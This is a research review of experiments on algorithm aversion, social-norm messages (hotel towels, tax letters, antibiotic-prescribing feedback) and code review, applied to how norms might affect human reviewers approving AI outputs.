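People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than a person. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Three Essays on Norms*, Bogard (2022) reports five experiments, conducted with Suzanne Shu, which suggest that much of it is really an aversion to unusual ways of deciding.

In the first experiment, 1,168 people read about a patient, Smith, whose blood test wrongly came back clear. Some read that doctors nearly always analyse such tests, and others that algorithms do. Smith had chosen either the usual method or the alternative, and participants rated how much he would regret his choice from 0 to 6. Expected regret was 1.72 points higher for choosing the algorithm than for choosing the doctor when doctors were the norm, and 0.55 points lower when algorithms were. In the second experiment, 548 people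 also said which method they would want for their own test. They were about 44 percentage points more likely to switch away from Smith's method if it was the unusual one.

The blood-test story has a flaw, though, because participants read that the usual method was 99% accurate but got no figure for the alternative. Smith had given up a method known to be accurate for one of unknown accuracy, which people might regret whatever everyone else does. Bogard and Shu recognised that people may infer accuracy from popularity, so in another experiment they asked 390 people how normal it was to navigate by Google Maps. Those who thought it more normal were more willing to use it, but people who like Google Maps probably overestimate how many others use it.

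In the final experiment, Bogard and Shu showed 911 people the same ten forecasts of baseball players' careers, attributed to either a talent scout or an algorithm. Participants then read that professional teams mostly rely on scouts, or that they mostly rely on algorithms, and chose which source would determine their bonus. The odds of abandoning the source they had watched were about 6.6 times as high if they had read that teams mostly rely on the other one. This is good evidence that a norm can change which source people rely on. The influence may well be informational, since what professional teams do is a reasonable clue to what works. But participants chose a source for all future forecasts and never accepted or rejected an individual forecast.

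Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, studied what people recommend after seeing the popular option fail. They told 594 people about a test of college admissions in which either a human officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students who later failed to graduate. Participants also read that one of the two methods was the convention. The college had used it for ten years, about 85% of colleges used it, and the admissions system depended on it. Participants then recommended either officers or algorithms for future use.

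| Who made the errors | Recommended algorithms, officers the convention | Recommended algorithms, algorithms the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | 44.5% | 82.0% |
| Algorithm | 10.8% | 19.3% |

Tariq and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion disappeared in these recommendations when algorithms were the convention. People were then about equally likely to recommend an officer who had failed (18.0%) and an algorithm that had failed (19.3%). But the table shows that about four in five people rejected an algorithm they had seen fail, whether or not algorithms were the convention. The convention made a much bigger difference when the officer had failed.

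Ratings of how serious the errors were followed a similar pattern. People rated the algorithm's errors 5.01 out of 6 when officers were the convention and 4.91 when algorithms were. Their ratings of the officer's errors rose from 4.23 to 4.60, which accounts for most of the narrowing between the two. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the 85% figure, because participants learned it together with the ten years of use and the system's dependence.

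### Anticipated regret

Bogard and Shu explain their results with Norm Theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. When an unusual choice turns out badly, people can easily imagine having done the usual thing instead, so they feel more regret. Expecting this regret gives them a reason to do the usual thing. By this reasoning, a reviewer whose team accepts nearly everything an AI writes would expect less regret from wrongly approving an output, so she would need to be more suspicious before rejecting one.

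Expected regret seems to explain only part of the norm's effect. In the second blood-test experiment, it accounted for about a sixth of the effect on people's own choices (0.31 of 1.88 in the statistical model). That share is uncertain because Bogard and Shu measured expected regret but didn't vary it separately.

In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) tested the idea by asking 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. The employee can use an AI tool or ask a senior analyst, and sees what others do. The story had eight versions, in a 2 × 2 × 2 design that varied whether the usual practice was to use AI or ask the analyst, whether the employee followed it, and whether the employee observed colleagues or a superior. In every version the client was disappointed with the report. Participants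 then rated how much regret they would feel in the employee's place, from 1 to 5.

| What the employee did | Usual practice | Regret, colleagues observed | Regret, superior observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | Ask the analyst | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Used AI | Use AI | 3.82 | 4.01 |
| Asked the analyst | Use AI | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Asked the analyst | Ask the analyst | 3.13 | 3.28 |

Using AI raised regret by 0.89 points, and breaking the norm raised it by 0.25. In the first blood-test experiment, the norm had mattered about twice as much as the algorithm. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest the results differed because more was at stake in the earlier studies. The 99% figure may also have inflated the earlier effect, since the office story made no claims about accuracy.

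An AI norm roughly halved the extra regret from using AI, from 1.14 points to 0.62. Nearly all of this effect was in the versions where the employee used AI. When the employee had asked the analyst instead, average regret was about 3.2 whether or not asking the analyst was the usual practice. If reviewers are similar, hearing that "everyone uses it" may reassure those who accept an AI's work without putting much pressure on those who refuse it.

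Kornowicz and colleagues measured how much regret participants imagined feeling after a bad outcome, not whether they would approve an AI output. The story specified what the participants had chosen, and they never saw an AI output or had a chance to reject one. Someone who expects to regret relying on AI may still rely on it when a deadline is close.

### Colleagues or a superior

Kornowicz and colleagues expected more regret when the norm came from a superior. Regret was 0.16 points higher in those versions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). The 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.36, so this result does not show that the two sources are equally influential.

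The comparison is also a poor test of influence. If people cared more about a superior's example, they should regret breaking it more and following it less, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. The table allows a better comparison, in which breaking the norm raised average regret by 0.24 points when colleagues set the example and by 0.22 when a superior did. These figures don't suggest that superiors matter more, but each version had only 22 to 36 participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The superior in the story also only used the tool or asked the analyst. A superior who tells staff to use AI and decides on their promotion might have more influence.

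### Who takes the blame

Kornowicz and colleagues also asked participants to explain the decision in their own words and to say how they would justify it to a manager. Many shifted the blame. Some said they had overestimated the AI, and others said they had overestimated the analyst. When the employee had asked the analyst even though using AI was the norm, a recurring answer was that the analyst was at fault.

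Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that people assign less blame to technology than to humans, which leaves more of it with the person who relied on the technology. A developer who merges a faulty change may have a weaker excuse if an AI approved it than if a senior colleague did. They also cite research suggesting that people sometimes delegate to algorithms to avoid blame. Whether relying on AI exposes people to blame or protects them from it probably depends on what the organisation accepts as an excuse, and "everyone here uses it" could become one.

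### Using AI can look bad

A reviewer may know that colleagues use AI without knowing whether they respect people who do. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on this injunctive norm, with 4,439 people. People who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and motivated, and others did see them that way. A 2024 poster by the same researchers, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, reports that observers also rated AI users as lazier than people who got help from other sources. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

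Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism* describes a randomised experiment by Johns Hopkins University researchers, in which 276 clinicians evaluated a physician who used generative AI as a primary tool, used it to verify a decision, or did not use it. They rated the physician who used no AI highest, the one who used it for verification lower, and the one who relied on it as a primary tool lowest. Anderson's (2025) *Doctors using AI for clinical decision-making viewed negatively by peers, study finds* reports that the same clinicians nonetheless viewed AI positively overall.

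In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers who looked at identical code rated the software engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the engineer had used AI. The difference was larger for women and older workers. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that using AI to write code or organise schedules attracted far less criticism than using it for social tasks. The two findings are compatible, because the milder criticism can still be enough to worry an engineer. All of these studies measured opinions of the person who used AI, so they don't show whether reviewers would also have rejected more of that person's work.

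### Accepting advice while someone is watching

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether such worries change how people treat an AI's recommendations. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to identify objects in 50 blurred pictures. Workers gave a first answer, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch if it differed from theirs. A human resources (HR) specialist would score the workers, and the firm offered about 30% of them a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while the others knew that she would also see how often they had switched after seeing the AI's recommendation.

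| | HR sees accuracy only | HR also sees switches |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose switches were visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. As in the film-review experiment, people became more willing to reject the AI's advice but no better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

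In Almog's model, a careful worker would switch to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below κ, the probability that the AI is right. If she expects each switch to be as bad for her as losing λ in accuracy, she would switch only when her confidence is below κ − λ. With κ at 85% and an invented λ of 10 points, she would keep any answer she is at least 75% sure of, giving up only the switches that help least. But the real workers lost about as much accuracy as if they had given up 14% of their switches at random, so they must have rejected some recommendations that would have helped them a lot.

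Workers had some reason to worry. Almog later paid returning workers to rate one another's records, with rewards that depended on their partner's accuracy in the next job. The raters marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. All the raters had just used the AI themselves, so widespread use may not remove the stigma. Telling workers that the HR specialist already knew about their good track record made no difference either.

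Some of this may have little to do with AI. A worker who often changes her answer also reveals that her first answers were poor. She might be just as reluctant to be seen switching to a human expert's answer, but Almog did not test human advice. He did find that 25.8% of workers wanted public feedback praising their confidence in their own judgement if it would also disclose their AI use, compared with 11.9% if it would not. However, he had reminded them that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which could have prompted that choice.

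### When the norms conflict

Suppose a developer learns that 90% of her team use a coding agent, but suspects that her manager thinks people who depend on it are lazy. The descriptive norm makes accepting the agent's work feel safe, while the injunctive norm gives her a reason to reject some of it to show that she thinks for herself. Which norm influences her more probably depends on whether others can see her decision. Colleagues seldom see how she answers a permission prompt, so the descriptive norm may matter more there. She has more reason to worry about her image when she merges a change under her own name.

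The worry is an unreliable safeguard. It made Almog's workers less accurate because the AI was right far more often than their own first answers, 55% of which were correct. The same reluctance could prevent false approvals if reviewers knew more than the AI. The clinicians' preference for AI as a means of verification might encourage real checking, or just lead people to say they had checked. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, points out that some employees may hide their use of AI. Their colleagues then don't know that the work needs a closer look.

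An employer could try to settle the conflict by requiring staff to use AI. None of these experiments tested such a rule, but Almog's comes closest, because the AI was part of the job and the HR specialist was told to judge workers only on their expected accuracy at the same AI-assisted task. Workers still switched less often when their switches were visible. Requiring staff to use the tool may therefore not make them accept its recommendations. If the employer also tracks acceptance rates and rewards high ones, staff could start approving outputs they would otherwise have questioned.

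## Norm messages to hotel guests, taxpayers and doctors

An employer that wants staff to accept more or less of an AI's work could tell them what their colleagues do. Hotels, energy companies, tax offices and health services have sent such messages for years, and researchers have compared them with plain messages in randomised trials. None of the trials involved AI, but they show how much a statement about other people changes everyday behaviour. In some trials, the recipients were doctors making decisions about their own patients.

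### Hotel towels

Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008), in *A Room with a Viewpoint*, put signs in the bathrooms of 190 rooms at a mid-priced American hotel. Some signs asked guests to reuse their towels to help save the environment. Others added that almost 75% of guests asked to reuse their towels had done so. Of the 433 guests analysed, 35.1% of those in rooms with the environmental sign reused a towel, compared with 44.1% of those in rooms with the norm sign. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, as the reported test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.054.

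A second experiment at the same hotel, with 1,595 observations, gave a clearer result. Towel reuse was 37.2% with the environmental sign and 44.5% across four norm signs. The norm sign about guests who had stayed "in this room" did best, at 49.3%, compared with 42.8% for the other three. A room's previous occupants are no better a guide than guests across the hall, so better information can't explain the extra effect. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people have learned to follow local customs and apply that habit too broadly. If so, "most people on this project approve" might influence a developer more than "most developers approve", even when it is no more informative.

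W. P. Carey School described the norm signs as "much more effective" than others, without giving figures. Later trials don't support so strong a claim. *Using Normative Social Influence to Promote Conservation Among Hotel Guests* (Schultz, Khazian and Zaleski, 2008) found that norm messages worked better when they described both what guests did and what they approved of. In its first experiment, with almost 400 observations per group, the descriptive norm (what guests did) had no detectable effect on its own. Reese, Loew and Steffgen tried the signs at resorts in Austria and Switzerland and found no overall advantage over an environmental appeal.

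Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, recorded 724 stays at a German hotel. Towel reuse was 81.9% with norm signs and 83.7% with the environmental sign. Among the norm signs, reuse was lower with the one about guests "in this room" (78.0%) than with the one about hotel guests in general (85.6%). Norm signs also showed no advantage at a second, smaller German hotel. People in a pilot survey had guessed that only 46% of guests reuse their towels, so the 75% stated on the signs was probably higher than many guests expected. But guests at the first hotel already reused towels more often than that, which left few people to persuade.

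Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016) combined seven towel studies, most of which had found no significant effect on their own. They calculated that the combined data were about 37 times as likely if norm signs worked as if they did not, which seemed to be strong support. Carlsson et al. (2017) objected that this method treats every guest as part of one big study, although the hotels differed in their usual reuse rates and in how many guests saw each sign. The method can give absurd results. Adding the third study raised the combined effect, even though that study had found a weaker effect than the first two.

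A conventional average of the seven studies implies that norm signs raise the odds of reuse by about 25%, which would take a hotel from 35% of guests reusing their towels to about 40%. The ratio of 37 falls to between 7 and 12 if the effect is the same in every hotel. If the effect varies even modestly between hotels, as the German results suggest it does, the evidence becomes inconclusive.

### Energy use and the pull of the average

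Unlike towel reuse, which is a yes-or-no choice, electricity use can be above or below the neighbourhood average. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, left notes on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California, giving each household's electricity use and the neighbourhood average. Half of the notes also had a drawn face, smiling if the household had used less than average and frowning if it had used more.

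| Household's earlier use | Change with the average only (kWh a day) | Change with the average and a face (kWh a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | −1.22 | −1.72 |
| Below average | +0.89 | +0.24 |

The message worked as intended on heavy users, but light users began to use more. A smiling face showing approval of their low use removed most of the increase.

Every group received a note, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with norms. Households that use little electricity in one fortnight tend to use more in the next, because some of them were away or had an unusually quiet week. But Schultz and colleagues drew the faces on a random half of the notes, so this would affect both columns equally. The difference between 0.89 and 0.24 is good evidence that approval restrains light users. The 0.89 alone is weaker evidence that seeing the average encouraged them to use more.

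*Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed trials of the Home Energy Reports that Opower posted to American households. The trials included about 600,000 treatment and control households. The reports compared each home with similar neighbours, rated its performance and gave advice on saving energy. They reduced electricity use by 2.0% on average. The reduction was 6.3% among the tenth of households that had used the most electricity and 0.3% among the tenth that had used the least. As a group, the lightest users did not increase their use, perhaps because the reports praised them.

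A dashboard that shows each reviewer the team's average rejection rate could reproduce the San Marcos problem in a software team. Reviewers who reject less than average might look harder, but those who reject more might relax. If they reject more because they notice more errors, the dashboard would make the team's best reviewers less careful.

### Late taxpayers

Tax reminders avoid this problem because they go only to people who have not paid on time. In *The Behavioralist as Tax Collector*, Hallsworth, List and colleagues (2017) varied the reminder letters that the British tax authority sent to more than 100,000 people who owed tax. About a third of those who got the standard letter paid within 23 days. A letter adding that nine out of ten people pay on time raised that share by a little over one percentage point, and one that also told recipients they were in the small minority who had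 not yet paid raised it by about five.

The second sentence made people compare themselves with the norm without adding new information about it, which suggests that the larger effect came from discomfort at being an exception. A plain notice that most reviewers approve resembles the weaker letter, and "you are one of the few who rejected this" resembles the stronger one. The trial had a short deadline, so some of the extra payers may have paid later anyway.

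### When most people do the wrong thing

Goldstein and colleagues advise using norm messages only when most people already behave as the sender wishes. Cialdini and colleagues (2006), in *Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact*, showed what can happen otherwise. They placed marked pieces of wood along paths in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors often steal fossilised wood. Visitors stole nearly 8% of the pieces where a sign deplored how many past visitors had taken wood, but less than 2% where a sign asked them not to take any.

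In a warning like the first one, the descriptive norm (many people steal) undercuts the injunctive norm (stealing is bad). Visitors who read that many people steal may infer that thieves rarely get caught, or that one more piece will make no difference. Those who had never thought of taking wood also learn that it is an option.

Campaigns for safer use of AI could easily make this mistake. If a security team complained that most developers approve commands unread, a developer who had been reading every command would learn that she was unusual. Asking people to read the commands avoids this. *Hotels re-explored* describes another option, which is to report a trend instead of a level, for example by saying that more people are adopting the better habit. In a café, a message of this kind persuaded customers to switch from disposable to reusable cups. The trend has to be real, though, and approval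 rates for permission prompts seem to have been moving the other way.

### Letters to English general practices

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for infections that antibiotics can't cure, which helps bacteria to become resistant. In *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 1,581 English general practices, all with prescribing rates in the top 20% for their area, to receive a letter or not. England's Chief Medical Officer signed the letter. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, which helped to run the trial, it told doctors that 80% of local practices "prescribe fewer antibiotics per head than yours". It also suggested three ways to prescribe less, including giving patients advice on self-care.

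Over six months, pharmacies dispensed 131.25 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients in the control practices and 126.98 in the practices that got the letter, a reduction of 3.3%. That is about 73,000 fewer items, and the mailing cost around six pence per item avoided. The difference was similar from month to month and disappeared once the control practices received the letter too. In the same trial, posters and leaflets aimed at patients made no significant difference. Hallsworth and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of the norm from that of the letter's famous signatory or its practical advice.

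They also could not measure whether doctors had cut only unnecessary prescriptions. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 prescriptions are unnecessary. A 3.3% reduction removes 33, and all 33 could be unnecessary if the doctors became more discriminating. But the total would also fall by 33 if they just prescribed a little less to everyone, in which case only about 7 would be unnecessary and 26 patients would go without a drug they needed.

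Some evidence supports the first possibility. Nearly the whole reduction was in penicillins and macrolides, which doctors usually prescribe for coughs, colds and sore throats, where unnecessary use is common. But some patients with those symptoms do need antibiotics. A speaker quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Reminder letters sent to GP practices cut antibiotic prescribing by 3.3%* said that some doctors prescribe more because of the patients they have. A reviewer may likewise approve more than her colleagues because her agent does simpler work.

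### Ranking, justification and suggested alternatives

An American trial dealt with part of this problem by counting only prescriptions that guidelines rule out. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied 248 clinicians at 47 practices for 18 months in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. All the clinicians received education about the guidelines. The researchers also randomly assigned each practice to one of the eight possible combinations of three interventions, from none to all three.

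In one intervention, peer comparison, a monthly email told clinicians whether they were "top performers", those with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. In another, they had to justify the prescription in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. The third showed them alternatives to antibiotics when they entered a diagnosis. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, explains that the researchers chose these methods because they doubted that ignorance of the guidelines was the problem.

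| Group | Inappropriate prescribing before | At the end of the trial | Extra fall compared with education only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Prescribing fell by 11 points among clinicians who received only education, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made peer comparison look about three times as effective as it was. The education may have worked, or doctors may have taken more care because they knew someone was counting their prescriptions. The same problem can arise when a programme without a clear control reports a large improvement. *Antimicrobial tele-stewardship strategies and their application to the rural outpatient setting*, a review, cites a fall of 14.9 points at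 three clinics in a programme that included peer comparison, but much of a fall that size could come from other parts of the programme.

Comparing doctors with top performers also avoids the rebound seen in San Marcos. A doctor who prescribes less than average but more than the top performers still has something to aim for, whereas a comparison with the average would give her a reason to relax.

The researchers followed the practices for another year after ending all the interventions. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) gives the prescribing rates, with starting values slightly higher than those in the table above.

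| Group | When the interventions stopped | A year later | Gap to education only, at the start and end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 14.2% | 11.8% | |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 → 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 → 5.5 points |

Within a year, written justification had lost most of its advantage, while peer comparison had kept more than half. Only the peer comparison group was still doing significantly better than the controls, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports that the researchers think the emails made careful prescribing part of doctors' "professional self-image", whereas written justification depended on a software prompt that was no longer there.

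The explanation is plausible, but the lasting effect may be smaller than it looks. The peer comparison practices were already 4.2 points below the education-only group before the trial began, and 5.5 points below a year after it ended.

An earlier pilot of the same three interventions was too small to show whether they work. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell and colleagues (2016) found that inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the fall was not significantly associated with any of the interventions. The meta-analysis *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* lists an effect of 0.44 standard deviations for this pilot, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.94, so the data are about as consistent with no effect as with a very large one.

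In the pilot, prescribing for sinusitis and sore throats, where antibiotics are sometimes right, fell only from 50.3% to 44.7%. Doctors seem to have cut back mainly where antibiotics are useless, which is consistent with better sensitivity. But a doctor who wants to prescribe can record a cold as sinusitis. That would lower the prescribing rate for colds and raise the rate for sinusitis without changing the patient's treatment. Similarly, a reviewer whose employer scores her only on "high-risk" commands could start to label fewer commands as high-risk.

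### The cost of being ranked

Peer comparison can do harm even when it fails to change behaviour. *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being* (Reiff et al., 2022) describes a five-month experiment with 199 primary care doctors and 46,631 patients. Every doctor saw the share of recommended preventive care, such as screening tests, that their patients had completed. According to UCLA Health, some also saw their own rank and a list of the 25 doctors with the highest scores. The ranking didn't improve preventive care, but it lowered job satisfaction from 5.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale and increased burnout.

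Reiff and colleagues concluded that doctors read the ranking as a sign that their leaders did not support them. In another group, the leaders received training in how to support doctors, which reduced the harm.

Doctors also had limited control over the score, because a patient can ignore a recommendation. In the antibiotics trial, the score depended on what the doctor prescribed, and many doctors could reach the top group, which may make such comparisons easier to bear. Reiff and colleagues' result prompted the University of Southern California to register a separate analysis of whether the antibiotics emails had harmed job satisfaction.

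An AI reviewer's score might fall somewhere between the two. Reviewers control whether they approve an output, but not how many bad outputs they receive or how hard the faults are to spot. Publicly ranking reviewers by missed errors could punish those who get the hardest work, and they might respond by rejecting anything unfamiliar.

### Why published effects are too large

Norm messages are a kind of nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared the nudges that academics publish with those that governments use. They obtained the records of 126 trials, including failed ones, run by two organisations that test nudges for American government agencies. The trials covered 23 million people.

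| Source of the trials | Average effect | Relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals (26 trials) | 8.7 points | +33.4% |
| Government trials (126 trials) | 1.4 points | +8.0% |

They estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. Suppose that 17.5% of a control group takes some desired action and a nudge truly adds 1.4 points. With 200 people in each group, chance alone moves the difference up or down by several points, and only a difference of at least 7.4 points is statistically significant. If journals print only significant results, every published positive result will overstate the effect at least fivefold, even if every researcher is honest.

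Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* and found an average effect of d = 0.43, though they saw signs of publication bias. Maier and colleagues (2022) replied with *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. After correcting for the bias, they estimated the average at 0.04, with an interval that reached down to zero. If 17.5% of people would act without a nudge, an effect of 0.43 would mean about 13 more people in every hundred, compared with about one more for an effect of 0.04.

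Any correction for missing studies depends on assumptions about what those studies found. The government trials need no correction because the whole set is available, so they provide a rough check on the corrected estimate. Their rise from 17.5% to 18.9% is equivalent to d = 0.05. The corrected estimate therefore seems about right for the average, but "no evidence" is too strong a summary because the trials clearly show a small positive effect. Both averages also mix many kinds of nudge. Some may work well and others not at all, so a designer can't tell from an average near zero whether a particular kind works.

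Trials can mislead even when researchers publish them all. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), Allcott analysed 111 trials of the Opower reports. Predictions based on the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, probably because the energy companies that joined first had unusually willing customers. An AI company that tests a peer cue on its most enthusiastic users could likewise overestimate the cue's effect on other users.

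Some effects in this section need a smaller discount. Carlsson et al. found no sign of publication bias in the seven towel studies, although tests on so few studies could easily miss it. The letter to English practices was tested in a registered trial with 1,581 practices and official dispensing data, and its effect was a modest 3.3%. By November 2018 a letter of this kind had become standard practice in England, and *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices* describes later trials of new versions. For an untested norm message about AI outputs, a change of one or two points seems a better first guess than the nine points found in the first towel experiment.

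### Why approval is different

In most of these trials, the sender already knew what the recipient should do. Every late taxpayer should pay, and no patient with an ordinary cold needs antibiotics, so a message that pushes everyone in that direction helps if it works. But a company asks people to review AI outputs because it doesn't know in advance which ones to accept.

The message "Most reviewers approve" therefore has no natural place on a review screen, because it can make reviewers more willing to approve without making them better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. The invented reviewer sees 20 harmful outputs in 1,000. If the message raised her approval rate by 1.4 points, the average effect in the government trials, she would wrongly approve about one more harmful output and wrongly reject about 13 fewer harmless ones. That effect is small for one reviewer, but across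 a million outputs it would add roughly a thousand false approvals.

A message meant to lower approval can also lead reviewers to make mistakes. If an employer copied the English letter and told the reviewers with the highest approval rates that 80% of their colleagues approve less than they do, those reviewers would probably reject more. That would help if they had been careless, but if they approve more because they get safer outputs, most of the extra rejections would be of good work.

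A norm message could still be useful if it described how people review requests instead of what they decide. Opening a script before allowing a command to run it is nearly always right, whether the reviewer then approves or refuses. A message saying that most colleagues do this would be much closer to the messages in the towel and tax trials, and it could improve sensitivity if people found useful information when they looked. The message would have to be true, though, and fewer than half of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they read permission requests carefully. A company might do better to report that most people look harder at risky requests, once it had checked that they do.

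Employers could also copy the American trial more closely by comparing reviewers on errors, but the errors would be hard to find. The doctors' emails relied on guidelines that label certain prescriptions as inappropriate. No such list exists for most AI outputs, so the employer would probably have to plant bad outputs for reviewers to catch. It would also have to count false rejections, because otherwise reviewers could become top performers by rejecting everything.

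Such a ranking would be unfair because it would rest on too few outputs. If a reviewer catches 60% of harmful outputs in the long run and her employer plants 20, she could score anywhere from 8 to 16 by luck. Equally skilled reviewers would end up at opposite ends of the table. Given what happened to the doctors in Reiff and colleagues' experiment, an employer should probably collect results for months before telling reviewers, privately, where they stand.

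### What the doctors' response shows about experts

Peer comparison changed the doctors' prescribing even though they were experts who had made the same decisions thousands of times before. But we can't tell from these trials whether experts respond more or less than other people, because nobody sent the same message to both. Comparing the 3.3% drop in prescriptions with the 2.0% drop in electricity use doesn't help, because the decisions and the messages were too different.

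The American doctors had just taken a course on the guidelines and presumably knew that antibiotics don't cure colds. They had probably been prescribing them out of habit or to satisfy patients, and the peer comparison emails gave them a reason to act on what they knew. Reviewers who can recognise a dangerous command but click "allow" by reflex may be in a similar position. Peer comparison is much less useful to reviewers who can't tell whether a command is dangerous.

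The messages also agreed with the medical evidence. No trial tested whether doctors would go against the evidence if told that most of their colleagues did. The trials therefore don't show whether an expert who has found a fault in an AI's output would keep to her judgement or give in when a majority had approved it.

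## Code reviewers who see the author's identity and earlier comments

The doctors who received norm messages learned how colleagues prescribed in general. Software developers reviewing each other's code get a more specific peer cue, because they can read colleagues' comments on the change they are judging. They also see who wrote the change.

### What the page shows

A developer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request. On GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, the pull request's page shows a title and description, the author's name and picture, and the old and new lines of code. Automated tests run on the change, a practice called continuous integration (CI), and the page shows whether the change passed. Reviewers comment on particular lines, ask for corrections or approve. Someone with permission then merges the change into the shared code.

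*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) cites research on three open-source projects in which three to five reviewers took part in each review. Common review tools show each comment to everyone as soon as it is posted, so later reviewers can usually see earlier comments when they start.

Some of these cues are better evidence than others. Test results and comments on particular lines are about the change itself. An author's record shows how good their work usually is, so it can justify more or less suspicion, but it can't show which lines are wrong. A photograph isn't evidence about the change or the author's usual work. The value of an earlier approval depends on whether the approver read the code.

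### What reviewers look at

In *Beyond the Code Itself*, Ford, Behroozi and colleagues (2019) had 42 computer science students review a small change to a tic-tac-toe game while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The students saw the code and its author's profile page. The author was Abby, Tim or Pat, whose profiles differed only in name and picture. Some students got a correct change and others got one with a bug.

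The researchers analysed the eye movements of 20 of the 42 students. On average, they spent 57% of their viewing time on the code, 32% on technical signals such as the author's past contributions, and 10% on social signals such as the author's name and picture. All 20 looked at the picture, but when the researchers asked all 42 students what they had considered in making their decision, only one mentioned it.

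This is a reason to distrust surveys about which cues matter, but it doesn't show that the picture changed anyone's decision. A student who glanced at a face and then ignored it could truthfully not mention it. The study was also too small to compare how often students accepted Abby's, Tim's and Pat's changes.

A different problem may be that reviewers who focus on the technical signals judge the code less accurately. Five of the 20 students spent about twice as long on the technical signals as on the code, or longer. One of them judged the change correctly, two accepted a bug and two couldn't decide. Of the other 15, 11 judged correctly. With so few people, this difference could be chance. It's also possible that students who were stuck on the code turned to the author's record for help and didn't get much from it.

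### The same code under different authors

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of author labels by varying the labels on 60 small changes from real open-source projects while keeping the code the same. They analysed the decisions of 36 students, who reviewed the changes in a brain scanner. For each change, students saw a picture of the supposed author for five seconds and then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change. The picture showed a woman, a man or a computer avatar representing an automated repair tool, although people had written all the changes.

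In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, students accepted 84.4% of the changes labelled as a woman's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 78.0% of those labelled as a machine's. The paper reports that people were 4% less likely to accept a machine's changes, which matches the gap between the machine label and the average of the two human labels. But the difference between the machine and man labels was less than two points, which could easily be chance in 1,722 decisions. Much of the larger gap comes from the high acceptance of changes labelled as a woman's, so the experiment is weak evidence of a penalty for machines.

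Each change also appeared under only two of the three labels, so the three rates come from overlapping but not identical sets of changes, and differences in the code may explain some of the gap between them. Huang and colleagues did not score the changes as good or bad, so we can't tell whether any label improved or worsened the students' judgement.

In their comments afterwards, the students described the machine's changes as worse than the human ones 23 times and as better 8 times. Some found the machine's code more confusing or harder to read. A label can apparently change what people think they see in code. Yet 35 of the 37 students who answered the questionnaire said they had noticed no difference between women's and men's code.

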